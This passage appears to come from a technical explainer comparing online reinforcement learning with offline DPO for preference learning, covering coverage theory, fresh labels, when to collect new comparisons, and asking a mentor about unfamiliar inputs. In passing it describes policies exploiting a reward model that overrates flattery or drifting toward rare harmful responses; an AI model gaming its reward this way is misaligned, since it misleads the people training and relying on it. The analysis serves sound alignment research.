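Christiano and colleagues normally collected comparisons throughout training, but in one variant they collected them all at the start. The resulting policies did poorly, and some behaved strangely. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it repeated the same rally endlessly. The researchers explain that the reward model captured only part of the true reward because the policy kept moving into new situations. An untrained Pong player misses most balls, so the early clips presumably showed many points lost and few won.

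### Sampling from the current policy

Standard reinforcement learning draws new responses from the policy during training, but it scores them with the old reward model instead of asking raters for new comparisons. DPO trains only on the responses in the dataset. Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs broader coverage than reinforcement learning. DPO needs global coverage, which means that one constant must bound the density ratio π/π_ref for every possible policy, so the reference policy must give every response a nonzero probability. Reinforcement learning needs this bound only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference policy.

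Their counterexample has three responses. The reference policy gives each of the first two half the time and never gives the third. The first two both have a true reward of 0, and β = 0.1. Suppose a new policy gives the first two 45.2% of the time each and the third 9.5% of the time. Its implicit reward for each of the first two is 0.1 · log(0.452/0.5), or about −0.01, which is close to the true reward for every response in the data. But the third response may be terrible, and because the reference policy never gives it, the new policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is infinite.

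DPO allows this because it computes the ratio π/π_ref only for responses in the dataset. The KL divergence is an average over the policy's own responses, so estimating it requires samples from the policy. Reinforcement learning draws these samples, so the penalty applies to the third response as soon as the policy gives it.

Reinforcement learning would also fail if the reward model could give the third response an unlimited score. Song and colleagues therefore assume that all scores lie between −R′ and R′, which developers can ensure by clipping. The optimized policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is then at most 2R′/β. With R′ = 1 and β = 0.1, that is 20 nats, enough for the optimized policy to always give a response that the reference policy gives once in 500 million samples. The reference policy may still provide very poor coverage of policies that differ from it this much.

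Song and colleagues tested the explanation by adding a KL penalty to DPO and estimating it on fresh, unlabeled samples from the policy. On the summarization task, this raised a 2.8-billion-parameter model's win rate from 44.4% to 50.5% and lowered its KL divergence from 69 to 49 nats. The method still did worse than full reinforcement learning, and they acknowledge that their theory may not explain the whole gap.

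### An argument that the two should be equivalent

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy and colleagues, 2025) proves that under idealized assumptions, online and offline training have the same set of best policies, whatever the comparisons cover. Suppose raters prefer response A to response B 88% of the time. A reward model fit to these choices scores A about 2 points higher than B. If β = 1 and the reference policy gives both responses equally often, the best policy for this reward gives A about e² ≈ 7.4 times as often as B. DPO reaches the same ratio directly, because its implicit reward gap must also be about 2 to fit the raters' choices.

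The proof requires exact optimization and a one-to-one match between the reward functions that the reward model can represent and those that the policies imply. With a reference policy, the policy class must also contain the best-fitting policies. The result is compatible with the counterexample. When the comparisons leave the third response undetermined, the two methods share a set of solutions that includes bad policies. Song and colleagues exclude these policies for reinforcement learning by limiting the scores, but DPO's implicit reward has no such limit.

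In practice, online training did better even when Swamy and colleagues made the two procedures as similar as they could, using the same comparisons, starting policy and DPO loss for both. In the online version, the policy generated 25 summaries of each post, and the reward model picked the best and worst as a new training pair. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained policies' summaries to human-written ones.

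| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Online DPO | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Offline, then online DPO | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Because both versions penalized distance from the reference policy in the same way, Swamy and colleagues doubt that the penalty explains the whole gap. They propose that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A network needs fewer comparisons to learn a simple reward function than to learn a complicated policy. Online training then has to search only the policies that are best for some simple reward, while offline training searches all policies.

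If this explanation is right, the gap should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. The researchers tested this with two-word summaries, where online training added only about 1 percentage point. They also tried a reward that counts the words a summary shares, in order, with a hidden reference summary. To judge by this standard, a model would need the reference, which it could then copy. Online training brought no improvement here.

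Both results fit the prediction, but the second also fits Razin and colleagues' explanation that implicit rewards depend on particular tokens. That dependence is not a disadvantage when the true reward is also based on particular words. The experiments cover only summarization, with policies of up to 6.9 billion parameters.

### New samples are not new judgments

Swamy and colleagues point out that samples scored by the old reward model contain no new information about what people prefer. Li, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Policy Optimization in RLHF*, separate what such samples can fix from what they can't. Without a KL penalty, they bound the regret of a policy trained only on the responses in the dataset by

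2 · (reward error) + 2 · (prompt error) + 2 · (response error).

The reward error is the largest mistake in any score. The prompt and response errors come from using finite samples of prompts and responses. Drawing more responses from the policy removes the response error, given enough computing power, and adding unlabeled prompts reduces the prompt error. Only more comparisons reduce the reward error. If the reward error is 0.1 and the other two are 0.05 and 0.1, the bound starts at 0.5, and adding prompts and responses cannot bring it below 0.2.

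In a synthetic task with 50 comparisons, DPO's average reward was 0.44 below the best policy's. Sampling new responses reduced the gap to 0.32, and adding 100 unlabeled prompts reduced it to 0.20. With 500 prompts, it was 0.19. More prompts helped even less in Swamy and colleagues' summarization experiment, where nearly tripling them raised the win rate by about half a percentage point.

In the flattery example, a million new responses would not change the flattery weight. They could also do harm by giving the optimizer more chances to find flattering responses that the reward model overrates.

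### What new labels add

Fresh labels on the current policy's responses can be more useful than the same number of labels on old ones. Suppose the policy cites sources in 1% of its responses, while the best policy would do so in half of them. In about 2% of pairs of independent responses, only one response will cite sources, so 1,000 comparisons include about 20 that directly test the effect of citations. If those 20 lead to an update that raises the citation rate to 20%, the next 1,000 comparisons include about 320.

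Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, prove that this effect can build up over rounds. Let C measure how poorly the starting policy covers the best one, let R limit the distance between their weights, and let ε be the permitted error in the weights. Leaving out constants and some logarithmic factors, the number of labels needed is on the order of

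offline: C / ε²

fresh labels each round: C · log(R/ε) + R² / ε².

With C = 1,000, R = 4 and ε = 0.1, these come to 100,000 and about 5,300 labels. The omitted constants can be large, and the analysis assumes fixed features, raters who follow the Bradley–Terry model, and a best policy whose responses vary in every feature. Both approaches need on the order of C labels before they learn much, so the first round requires many labels if the starting policy almost never cites sources.

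Sampling only from the current policy can also make coverage worse. If the policy ends up citing sources 99% of the time, then once again only 2% of pairs differ in whether they cite sources. A policy that always flatters produces no pairs that show whether raters like flattery. The developer can avoid this by mixing in other responses, such as those from earlier policies. Kim and colleagues analyze a version that draws half of its data from the current policy and half from a fixed set with widely varying features. In their theory, this version needs only two rounds, and the number of labels no longer depends on C.

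Fresh labels have another advantage when the model is too simple to represent what raters want. Suppose raters like longer answers up to 200 words and shorter ones after that, but the reward can only rise or fall steadily with length. Comparisons of 50-word answers make it rise, and more of them won't change that. Comparisons of answers around 200 words flatten it, so the policy is no longer pushed to write more. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) prove a similar result for the case where the reward model can't represent the true reward and the policy has the same limitations. Standard RLHF and offline DPO then perform equally well even with unlimited data, but online DPO with true preference labels can beat both. If only the policy is too simple, online DPO loses this advantage, because RLHF finds the best policy available and online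 DPO may not.

### When to start a new round

The simplest trigger for collecting new comparisons is a fixed schedule. Asghari and colleagues tested a schedule in which they collected 25,600 labels per round, then retrained the reward model and the policy from their starting weights on all the labels so far. A budget of 200,000 labels allows about eight rounds. Shorter rounds help more but require more retraining, which their main method avoids by updating both models continually.

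A schedule can also vary the rate of labeling. For Atari games, Christiano and colleagues collected 500 comparisons from an untrained policy before reinforcement learning began. They then lowered the rate to about half its initial value after 5 million frames and a third after 10 million. Kim and colleagues' analysis supports collecting many labels early, when coverage is worst, but they also recommend a large final batch for precision.

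Christiano and colleagues trained the Atari reward model on only the latest 3,000 labels so that new labels would have enough influence. This suits the policy being trained, but it may contribute to the relearning failures described earlier, in which a reward model no longer guides a new policy through the early stages of training. A developer who plans to reuse the reward model should keep the old comparisons in the training set.

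Collecting comparisons on a fixed schedule uses up labels whether or not the policy has changed. A KL threshold avoids this by starting a new round only when the policy's KL divergence from the one that produced the latest comparisons reaches a set value. The KL penalty in the training objective can't replace this threshold because it can let the policy move further than the comparisons support. In the previous section's example, 1,000 comparisons could support no further gains beyond about 3 nats, but the penalty's limit of 2R′/β is 20 nats at β = 0.1. As with any KL limit, the policy can still produce rare, harmful responses without reaching the threshold.

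The developer should measure this distance from the latest policy but keep the original reference policy in the penalty. Kim and colleagues show that if the penalty switches to the new policy each round, K rounds of training on the same reward multiply each response's original probability by e^(Kr/β). Ten rounds at β = 1 therefore have the same effect as one round at β = 0.1, and with enough rounds the policy gives only the highest-scoring response.

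Rising uncertainty is a more specific trigger. The developer starts a new round of comparisons when the reward model is clearly more uncertain about the policy's latest responses than about held-out comparisons. This can detect a new kind of response that a KL threshold misses, but not an error that all members of an ensemble share, so collecting comparisons on a schedule is still useful as a backup.

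### Ask about unfamiliar cases

The developer can also request a judgment whenever a response is too far from anything raters have judged. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves a guarantee for a rule of this type. In the paper's setting, an agent receives one input at a time and either acts or asks a mentor, who demonstrates an action. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe (any irreparable harm), but the agent never observes this probability. The agent's regret is the mentor's probability of avoiding catastrophe over all steps minus the agent's own.

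Their main assumption, local generalization, is that an action the mentor chose for one input is almost as good for a similar input:

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖.

Here μ(x, a) is the probability of avoiding catastrophe when the agent takes action a on input x, m(x) is the mentor's action, and L is a constant. If L = 0.1 and two inputs are 0.05 apart, copying the mentor's action from one to the other lowers this probability by at most 0.005.

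This assumption is not enough by itself. Suppose the inputs fall into 10,000 narrow ranges. In each range, one of two actions is correct, and knowing the mentor's answer in one range doesn't help in another. With L = 1, a wrong action causes a catastrophe only about once in 40,000 times. But an agent that has asked about a few hundred ranges must guess in the rest, and half its guesses are wrong. Over a million steps, its chance of avoiding catastrophe is a few in a million, while the mentor is certain to avoid it. Plaut and colleagues prove that in the worst case, any agent that asks about a vanishing share of inputs fails in this way.

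The guarantee therefore also requires that the mentor's policy belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn. The agent keeps a weight for each candidate policy, lowers the weights of those that disagree with the mentor's answers, and uses the weights to choose a policy to follow. This learning keeps mistakes rare. Before acting, the agent finds the nearest input for which the mentor chose the action it is about to take. If that input is too far away, the agent asks the mentor instead, which limits how bad a mistake can be.

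Over T steps with n-dimensional inputs, the regret shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the number of questions grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). Both the regret and the share of steps with a question approach 0, but slowly if n is large. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a million steps require 100,000 questions with one dimension and about 720,000 with ten. With the thousands of dimensions in a language model's representation, the formula allows a question at almost every step.

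The theorem covers neither preference labels nor the training of a policy against a learned reward. Plaut and colleagues also left open whether an agent that asks few questions can earn high reward, rather than just avoid catastrophe, when its actions have irreversible effects. A developer can still adapt the rule by sending raters any response whose representation is far from those of all compared responses. This works only if raters judge nearby responses alike, which they don't when a correct program is close to one with a fatal bug. The agent in the theorem also asks the mentor at random times, and a developer can likewise send raters a random sample of the responses that are close to compared ones.
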